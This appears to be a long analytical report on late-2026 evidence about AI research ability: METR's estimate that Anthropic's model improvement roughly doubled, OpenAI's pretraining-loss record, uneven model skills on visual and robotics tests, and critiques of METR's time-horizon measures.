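METR tested one form of this skill by asking models to design new AI evaluations and having its researchers score them. Press accounts differ on whether the researchers found the designs useless or borderline useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of them useful. On either account, the models were not doing the researchers' job. Models can write the working code an evaluation needs, but an evaluation also needs a good idea of what is worth measuring.

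TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), focuses on that second requirement. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans.

With only 92 pairs, someone who guessed every answer would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing, though it is clearly below the human estimate. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. This suggests that large gains in coding and mathematics had not brought a comparable gain in taste. The rerun does not show that models' taste is getting worse, because a score slightly below chance could be bad luck.

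Experts can be wrong about research, and they often disagree with one another. A model that disagreed with them might occasionally have picked the better project, but TASTE can't detect this because it compares models' judgments with expert opinion, not with the results of carrying out the proposals.

Poor research taste is a small problem when experiments need little computing power, since an agent that can't choose between two ideas can try both. It is a much bigger problem when a single experiment uses a large share of a company's computing power. Agents are therefore closest to working alone on small experiments with a clear score.

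### Judging results

METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. Philosophy is far from AI research, but the task is useful because arguments, like research reports, can be fluent and still be bad. Epoch AI's office test, in which GPT-6 Astra misread its own pilot experiment, was closer to ordinary research.

Mistakes like these can undo good earlier work. An agent that runs a hundred sound experiments but misreads the most important one may base the next hundred on a false conclusion. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last. But this progress is hard to track because skilled people have to interpret each result, and they don't always agree.

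### Ratings

The tests compared AI systems with skilled or experienced people, but none shows that these people were the best in the field. The first and fourth ratings in the table could therefore be too low. The rating for judging results is the least certain of the "below professionals" ratings because it is based on a few very different tasks.

| Kind of task | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
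| Writing self-contained code | Level with professionals | Models usually matched or beat METR's skilled testers |
| Writing code for serving models | Below professionals | OpenAI's agents failed at three tasks in four |
| Running and monitoring experiments | Not fairly measured | The 79% success rate has no human baseline |
| Optimising a measured score | Level with professionals | Models did well against METR's testers and the ideas of 28 alignment researchers |
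| Choosing questions | Below professionals | The best model trailed the human estimate on TASTE by 17 points |
| Judging results | Below professionals | Models scored arguments worse than people and misread their own experiments |

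## How much AI has sped up AI development

An agent that writes good code does not necessarily help its developer build better models sooner. This section therefore distinguishes between activity, labour and progress. Activity is how much code a company produces, how many experiments it runs or how many hours its agents work. Labour here means work that people used to do and no longer have to. Progress is how quickly the company's models improve. Developers publish a lot about activity, less about labour and very little about progress.

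Suppose a company needs ten weeks to develop a better model: one to choose an idea, two to write the code, five for training runs and two to judge the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, that step takes one working day instead of two weeks. The whole project then takes 8.2 weeks, so the company moves 1.22 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that only to 1.25, because the other steps would still take eight weeks.

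In practice, companies also change how they work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Trying more ideas can turn up better ones, so the gain may be larger than 1.22 if the company has enough computers to run the extra experiments.

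### Code and agent hours

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Engineers may have written as much code as before. For example, if they kept writing 100 lines a day while Claude added 900, Claude's share would be 90%. The share also doesn't measure how important the code is or how much time engineers spend directing Claude and reviewing its work.

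The same filing put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put it at eight times for the second quarter and called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Productivity is unlikely to have risen more than fivefold in one quarter, so either the amount of code has become a much worse measure of productivity or the two counts use different definitions.

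OpenAI instead measured how long its agents ran. It reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. That is about 25 hours of agent time per researcher per workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that the ratio would be the same whether those hours produced five useful experiments or three useful ones and two dead ends. An agent that took three hours over a one-hour job would raise the ratio.

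The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its available computing power had grown significantly too, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

### Work that people no longer do

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This estimate comes closer to measuring labour, but people still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Those ratings may be too generous, because models in Epoch AI's office test preferred their own output to better human work.

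Even if the 26% figure is accurate, Claude leading that share of the work is not enough to double a company's output. If people lead the other 74% and could lead no more without Claude, the company gets through 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work as it otherwise would, before subtracting the time spent on supervision. To double output, Claude would also have to help a great deal with the work that people lead.

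OpenAI gives a small example of saved labour. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, which OpenAI links to agents' skill at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions so that it could work on other improvements. But people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents wrote.

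Staff opinions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing. METR's trial with outside developers had also shown that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

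### From code to progress

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. The simplest version of the model is

U = M^β

M is the growth in code, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the growth in a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This estimate leaves out any help AI gives with other work.

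The model assumes that extra code is useful even when nothing else increases. If code and other work had to grow in fixed proportions, instant coding could at most double the amount of code, because researchers could at most double the time they spend on everything else. An eightfold rise rules out that limit unless much of the new code is of little use. Kwa takes this possibility seriously because METR's own staff generate tools that they would never have written by hand. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Roughly correcting for this, and assuming that AI helps less with important code than with trivial code, lowers the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

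Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With computing power unchanged, 2.8 times as much research labour gives about 1.8 times the progress. Applying both formulas to the newer 45-fold figure gives 2.8 times the progress, well above METR's best estimate for Anthropic. This is another reason to doubt that the newer code is worth as much per line.

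### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

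METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's team was not unanimous. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. That range is a judgement, separate from the statistical interval for the test scores.

| Analysis | Speed of improvement compared with before |
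|---|---|
| Main fit to Anthropic's test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Fit that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be unsurprising) |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It judged that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

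Readers can't check these conclusions properly because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted evidence included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of improvement in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

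The hidden evidence does not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. But METR saw more than the test scores, so its estimate of about two deserves more weight than the scores alone would justify.

The assessment also shows how much a company's public statements can differ from its internal views. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already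 crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### How test scores become a rate

The main fit uses scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted each model's score against the date when most Anthropic staff got access to it, then compared the slopes before and after October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the later trend at 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier trend, scores previously rose by about 15 points a year.

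A single jump could also produce the 29-point total if it added 14 points to a year's ordinary progress of 15, but the next year would then bring only 15. Scores from models that Anthropic had not released kept rising quickly, which is evidence against a jump alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still believe in a jump with Mythos and no lasting change. dprkay finds that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

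Better training methods could also have raised the slope. Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, brought an earlier acceleration across the industry. Epoch AI found that their scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as other models'. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025. METR may therefore have measured the same gain from reasoning training, a year later.

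This explanation fits the lower estimate that METR got when it included other developers, and METR thinks non-AI causes were important in late 2025. It fits less well with the judgement that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but that judgement depends partly on redacted evidence. Later data could help distinguish the two explanations. A better training method could raise the slope once and leave it there, whereas help from AI should keep raising it as the models improve, unless something else becomes scarce.

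Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated, and the estimated rate of improvement depends on assumptions about how much harder the remaining questions are. If progress was unusually slow before October 2025, later progress would also look faster than it was. Most importantly, the tests consist mainly of tasks with gradable answers, so they don't show whether Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at messier work.

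### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published a record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. Developers can measure it before they teach the model to follow instructions or solve problems. For a text of N tokens, it is

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor has a loss of zero.

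*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability that a model assigns to the right token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

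Much of the sevenfold change may be a recovery from an earlier stall. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. As a rough check, two years at the old rate and nine months at the new one would reduce loss by about 0.16. Spread evenly over the whole period, that is about 0.06 a year, still 2.7 times the old rate, so the stall may not explain all of the change.

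A sevenfold change in loss also does not mean a sevenfold change in ability. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also publishes Anthropic's loss curve, explains that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The Epoch Capabilities Index does not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. To explain this gap, METR has hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use a series of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss scores one prediction at a time, while a model taking a test can write out many steps.

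The loss record is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's base models began to improve much faster in 2026, at least at predicting code, but it does not measure how much AI contributed.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

If AI speeds up research, and the research produces better AI, the process could keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three links:

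1. Better models provide more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on computing power.
3. More research effort produces better models.

Davidson thinks METR's assessment makes the first link look much stronger and the third slightly stronger. The second is the most disputed. Some economists expected extra labour to make little difference because computing power would be in short supply. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed, with no matching acceleration in computing power, rules out the strongest form of that view. A shortage could still slow progress later, and some new methods may work only in much larger training runs.

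Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions whether labour alone did so much. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as an explanation, but researchers also use computing power to test ideas. A company whose researchers became twice as productive would have a strong reason to double its computing power for experiments too. If both double, progress doubles in Greenblatt's formula, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and computing power a factor of 1.37. By this estimate, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, which lowers its share of the whole acceleration from 80% to 44%.

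Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, not from published figures for how much the company used, which weakens the argument. AI also deserves some of the credit for the additional experiments if it made them worth running. Either way, part of the gain would disappear if Anthropic could not get more chips.

Mowshowitz emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is easier to defend if computing power or some other input soon limits the gains. METR's finding counts against an immediate limit, but the material Anthropic redacted includes METR's evidence on bottlenecks.

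### Finding

By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had before October 2025, and AI was probably an important cause. If the overall rate did double, METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the increase implies that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, and Tadepalli's 44% implies about 1.4 times. Across METR's wider range for the overall rate, AI alone could have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.1 to 2.6.

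That estimate applies to one company. It would be much firmer if Anthropic published how much computing power it has used for experiments over time, and if METR found the same acceleration on tasks that no program can grade.

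## Why abilities are uneven across skills

The acceleration that METR found applies to well-specified tasks, and models remained much weaker at some other kinds of work. In the same period, some models lost money running small businesses and miscounted coffee mugs in a picture.

Jaggedness is how much the gap between a system's performance and that of a named group of people varies across tasks. The average gap measures how good the system is overall. A system that fell equally far short of professionals at everything would be weak but not jagged. A system that can add but can't prove theorems need not be jagged either, because the same is true of most people.

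A model is unreliable if it sometimes solves a task and sometimes fails the same one. Suppose two models each score 50% on 100 tasks that people find easy. The first solves each task on half of its attempts, so it is unreliable. The second always solves the same 50 tasks and always fails the rest, so it is jagged. Retrying helps the first model if someone can check the answers, but the second can't finish any job that includes a task it always fails without help.

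Some AI systems have uneven abilities because engineers designed them for one task. Stockfish, for example, plays chess but can't write a letter. The unevenness of general models is also partly deliberate, because their developers decide which skills to train hardest.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured jaggedness and unreliability in 18 models. Its 544 questions require no expertise, and more than half include a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and every model answered each question six times.

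| Model | Right at least once in four tries | Right on a single try | Right on all four tries | Right on all four tries at all four questions in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.9% | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95.3% | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.6% | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 86% in the last column, which requires 16 right answers in a row.

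Much of that drop reflects jaggedness rather than unreliability. If Gemini 4 Neon's errors had fallen at random, it would have got 16 tries in a row right only about 59% of the time (0.968¹⁶). It reached 86% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was even more consistent, and nearly always failed the same 2% of questions. The small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was unreliable, often getting a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right.

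These failures rarely mean that a whole skill is missing. When one of the 12 best models made an error in a family of four questions, it usually failed only one of them. Models from different companies often failed the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and few failed the other three.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64).

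The questions were a little harder for people than the title suggests. Individual testers, working without a calculator or other tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores. Someone with that accuracy whose errors fell at random would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test people this way, so the 86% is not evidence that the best models are less consistent than a person. They also kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so models should make fewer errors on ordinary questions.

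### One score for many skills

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single ability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, and the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 set at 150. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, released ten months after GPT-5, at 162.5.

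Epoch AI also publishes scores by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. The index's top score had been rising by about 15 points a year, so the 6-point gap between Astra's two subjects would equal about five months of progress if the subject scales are comparable. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software, a lead of 3 points over Astra, which is about as large as the margin of error on a single model's overall score.

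A single number for overall ability is useful only if models that are better at one skill are usually better at others, and they mostly are. Across the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, the published scores for mathematical and visual questions have a correlation of about 0.87, so either score predicts about three quarters of the variation in the other. The correlation is this high partly because the sample mixes small, cheap models with the largest ones. Among the nine best models, the correlation is about 0.73, which leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained.

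Some exceptions are large. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 93.3% on the mathematical questions under the 16-in-a-row rule, but on the visual questions Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 47.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 67.9%. A newer model can also be worse than an older one in one respect. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra clearly beat GPT-5.6 Sol on long office tasks because its analysis was better, although its presentation was worse.

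So one general factor probably explains most of the differences between models, but it can't explain the differences between skills. The formula doesn't include human performance, so the index gives a high D to any benchmark that every model fails, whether it tests graduate mathematics or counting shapes. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a set of 85 visual problems, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. The index would rate such a test as very hard. A model can therefore get a high score however uneven its skills are, as long as all the models are uneven in the same way.

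### The profile in 2025 and in late 2026

*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 proposal by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, avoids this problem by scoring AI systems on ten components from a standard theory of human cognition, each worth ten points. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but only 4 in visual processing and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

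A year later, models' mathematical ability far exceeded what that scale could measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Memory within a single session had also improved. According to the blogger Willison, Astra scored 100% on a test of finding specific items in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at up to a million. But finding an item in a text the model has just been given is different from remembering it a month later. A model's internal settings normally stay fixed while people use it, so anything it learns on a job survives only in notes or saved text.

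By November 2026 Mollick considered Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, meaning a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people. The remaining gaps Mollick found were in taste and judgement. In one test, Fable had to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It covered all 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, the next was a children's game, and Fable's readings of the poems left out what Auden had written about them. Fable fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it detected none of them itself.

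Mollick also says that the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors, which seems to contradict *Humanity's First Exam*. But most of Mollick's tests involved text and code, while most of the exam's wrong answers were about pictures.

### Controlling robots

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid by writing and running code. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only its notes and code, and then tried each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano and at adding a number on an abacus. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

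How well an AI model controls a robot depends as much on how the two are connected as on the model itself. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), models directed a simulated arm's movements step by step, and the best completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks. Models did far better when they supervised a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that had learned to turn instructions into coordinated movements. The models were also too slow to control a legged robot in real time, which takes about 83 commands a second. They could issue one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation between commands.

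*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model built specifically for robots, which turns camera images and instructions into actions. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in the order the line needed. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a 96% success rate, but also that Google did not disclose the number or duration of the attempts. A 4% failure rate could still stop an assembly line several times a day.

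Specialised robot models have uneven abilities too. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous version of Gemini Robotics succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but 36% at screwing one in. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that version 2.5 raised the success rate from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, but only to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

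General models are rated "below professionals" at handling household objects. This gap may partly reflect the hardware, because people use their own hands while the models control a robot's three-fingered hands. A person operating the same robot hands by remote control might also drop things.

### Candidate explanations

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Skills should therefore improve most where attempts can be checked easily and reliably. Mathematics and hacking fit this explanation, and so does the models' weakness at choosing research questions. The timing also fits. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index's top score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned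 to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Models evidently learn a skill much better when the results are easy to check, but easy checking is neither necessary nor enough. Models were still weak at counting the objects in a picture, which is as easy to check as arithmetic, and at putting dishes in a rack, which a simulator can check immediately. They became good at persuasion even though no program can check whether an argument convinced anyone.

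The speed of feedback explains some cases that ease of checking can't. A business's profit is easy to verify but takes months to appear, which is too slow to repeat thousands of times in training. Feedback also matters during use. Berman and colleagues found that on simple control tasks, newer models' first attempts were mostly no better than older models', and the larger gains came on later attempts, after the models had seen results. Slow feedback is a poor explanation for the simulated laundry, though, since each attempt produced a result quickly.

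A shortage of data is a better explanation for that failure. People have written an enormous amount of text and code, but few records exist of the exact movements that load a washing machine. Supervising a pretrained policy helps because the policy has already learned from examples of movement. Even so, some spatial skill seems to carry over from computer work. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, which was much better than earlier models at 3D modelling, used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with impressive results after five iterations. This was an OpenAI employee's demonstration, so it shows that the model can do this but not how often it succeeds.

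Poor perception is the explanation with the most direct evidence. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its 16-in-a-row score rose by 42 points on mathematical questions but only 3 on visual ones. Reasoning longer helps little when a model has misread the picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. However, poor perception can't explain why Fable's literature course was joyless.

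One of the most dramatic failures was a memory problem. ARC Prize found that Astra's score on unfamiliar games depended heavily on whether its earlier reasoning carried over between turns. Memory may matter for robots too. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave Astra a lasting record of where things were and a library of ready-made movements. Astra then guided a real humanoid through tidying a kitchen the system had not seen before. Because the researchers added the memory and the movements together, the demonstration can't show which mattered more.

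The last possible explanation is that models have trouble learning on the job. A person who loads a dishwasher badly five times has usually developed some feel for it by the sixth. The models in the robot test could carry forward only written notes and code, which can record which key plays which note but perhaps not how to grip a slippery plate. The same limit may explain why models struggle to pick up an office's unwritten standards.

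AI systems' lead in mathematics and coding is easier to explain than their weaknesses, because both fields combine reliable checking, fast feedback and plentiful data. Since both fields have all three, these cases don't show which matters most. Weak performance on pictures seems to come from poor perception, in robotics from missing movement data and slow responses, and in matters of taste from the lack of a reliable way to check answers. A developer could test the explanation for pictures by training a model on equal numbers of automatically checked questions about pictures and about arithmetic. If the model still did worse on pictures, the cause would lie in how models perceive images and not in how developers train them.

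### Closing or moving

Weaknesses have shrunk quickly on fixed tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on the visual families of *Humanity's First Exam*, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released within three months of it, scored 90.2%. Claude Fable rose from 30.5% to 62.4% between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

Researchers keep finding gaps with new tests partly because they leave out what models have already mastered, as in *Humanity's First Exam* and Epoch AI's office test. To learn whether weaknesses are becoming rarer overall, they would have to draw tasks at random from real work and use the same set for years.

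Unevenness can also grow while every weak skill improves, because it depends on the gaps between skills. In 2026, the gap between calculating and reading simple pictures narrowed, at least on *Humanity's First Exam*. The gap between proving theorems and judging which research is worth doing probably widened. Models went from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis, while the newest ones still scored near chance at picking the better of two research proposals.

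## From test scores to real-world leverage

An uneven system can top a ranking and still be hard to rely on. Real-world leverage, the ability to change outcomes that other people or institutions care about and may resist, depends on much more than a score. To infer leverage from a score, one has to accept five premises:

1. The score reflects the skill that the test is meant to measure.
2. The skill carries over to untidy tasks that nobody prepared for a test.
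3. The system is reliable enough to work unsupervised.
4. People, or agents themselves, can put it to use.
5. Using it changes outcomes even when others resist.

### What a score stands for

METR began the first version of its time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by saying that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. It therefore expressed AI ability in hours of human work, which is informative only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. That is mostly true of METR's software tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which the link was weak, one by METR on video understanding and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In fields like these, an employer could not use a time horizon to decide which jobs to give to AI.

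Witkin, the harshest critic of METR's chart, argued in *Against the METR graph* that people should stop using it. Witkin could identify 35 of the task families behind most of the chart, and 11 of those had published solutions that models might have memorised. The human completion times for 97 tasks came from only 286 successful attempts, about three per task, mostly by people from METR staff's professional networks. METR paid them by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest, so most had little reason to hurry. On short tasks, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

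When ErnestScribbler added uncertainty about human times to the calculation, the margins of error on the horizons grew by only 14%, although Witkin had expected the uncertainty from so few attempts to be enormous. That calculation can't correct for a group of testers who were all unusually slow, so Witkin's complaint about recruitment and pay still stands. Memorisation is a poor explanation for newer models' long horizons, since Claude Opus 4.6 still had a horizon of about 7 hours when METR removed the public tasks.

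Even a valid score may not measure how much better one model is than another. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts AI scores with temperature, where one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale. No measure of AI ability has units like that. A rise from 10% to 20% on a benchmark could be trivial or transformative, depending on what the newly solved tasks allow people to do. So a higher score is good evidence that a model has improved, but much weaker evidence of how much its owner has gained.

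### Large tasks and vague ones

Some very long projects suit AI systems. Cotra's examples are a web browser and a C compiler, which turns code into instructions a computer can run. By early 2026, AI agents had built imperfect versions of both, each of which would have taken a person weeks or months. It helped that the specifications were unusually exact and that an agent can find out within seconds whether a compiler handles a test program correctly.

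Agents have more trouble with vague or changing goals. In METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thought this should have been the headline result. Those models are now old, and agents had been improving about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, so the figure better shows how much messiness lowers performance than what current agents can do.

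### Naam's comparison

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam tried to measure that penalty. He converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons and compared these with figures from OpenAI and Google on work their own staff gave to agents. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

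Naam also estimated that the best model on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. If Naam used the same internal figures throughout, the two companies' models should have had horizons of six to seven hours, based on their benchmark scores.

OpenAI's published success rates support a figure of this size. Fitting METR's curve to the October rates for two- to four-hour and four- to eight-hour tasks gives an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. This is an extrapolation, because the tasks in both groups take far longer than that. OpenAI said in September that its "research intern" could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is consistent with the 17-minute estimate, since an agent may finish some three-day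 tasks and still fail one in five 17-minute tasks.

One reply to Naam is that the Epoch index is the wrong starting point, but METR's direct measurements suggest that the choice of starting point matters little for the ratios of 33 and 41. The best public models had a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November, and 80% horizons have typically been four to six times shorter, which implies an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours. The ratios of 133 and 177 are more doubtful. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would normally correspond to a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, far beyond anything METR has reported for a public model.

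Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. If so, the internal figures could understate what the best agents can do at work, but the ratios of 33 and 41 would not change, because they compare each company's internal results with its own models' scores. Anthropic has not published equivalent data.

Some real requests may also be impossible for an agent, however short they are, perhaps because it lacks a password. Suppose this is true of 15% of requests. The agent then has to succeed on 94% of the others (0.80/0.85) to reach 80% overall. If its 80% horizon would otherwise be a fifth of its 50% horizon, the impossible requests make the 80% horizon about five times shorter still. With 20% impossible, the agent would have to succeed on every other request. Whether this is unfair to the agent depends on what a person would have done, and a human colleague could often have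 asked someone for the password.

Staff also choose what to delegate. If they hand over only work that agents do well, the internal horizon will look too long. But explaining a five-minute job can take longer than doing it, so the short tasks that reach agents may be unusually awkward, which would make the horizon look too short.

Two differences between METR's tests and office work could be even larger. METR times people who are new to the code, whereas the companies' estimates may describe their own staff. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons ignore how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If this is right, the horizons are about ten times too long.

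| Possible cause | How much shorter it could make the internal horizon |
|---|---|
| METR times newcomers and the companies may time insiders | 5 to 18 times |
| Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty | About 10 times |
| 15% of requests are impossible | About 5 times |
| Choice of index | Less than 2 times |
| Selective delegation | Unknown, and could work in either direction |

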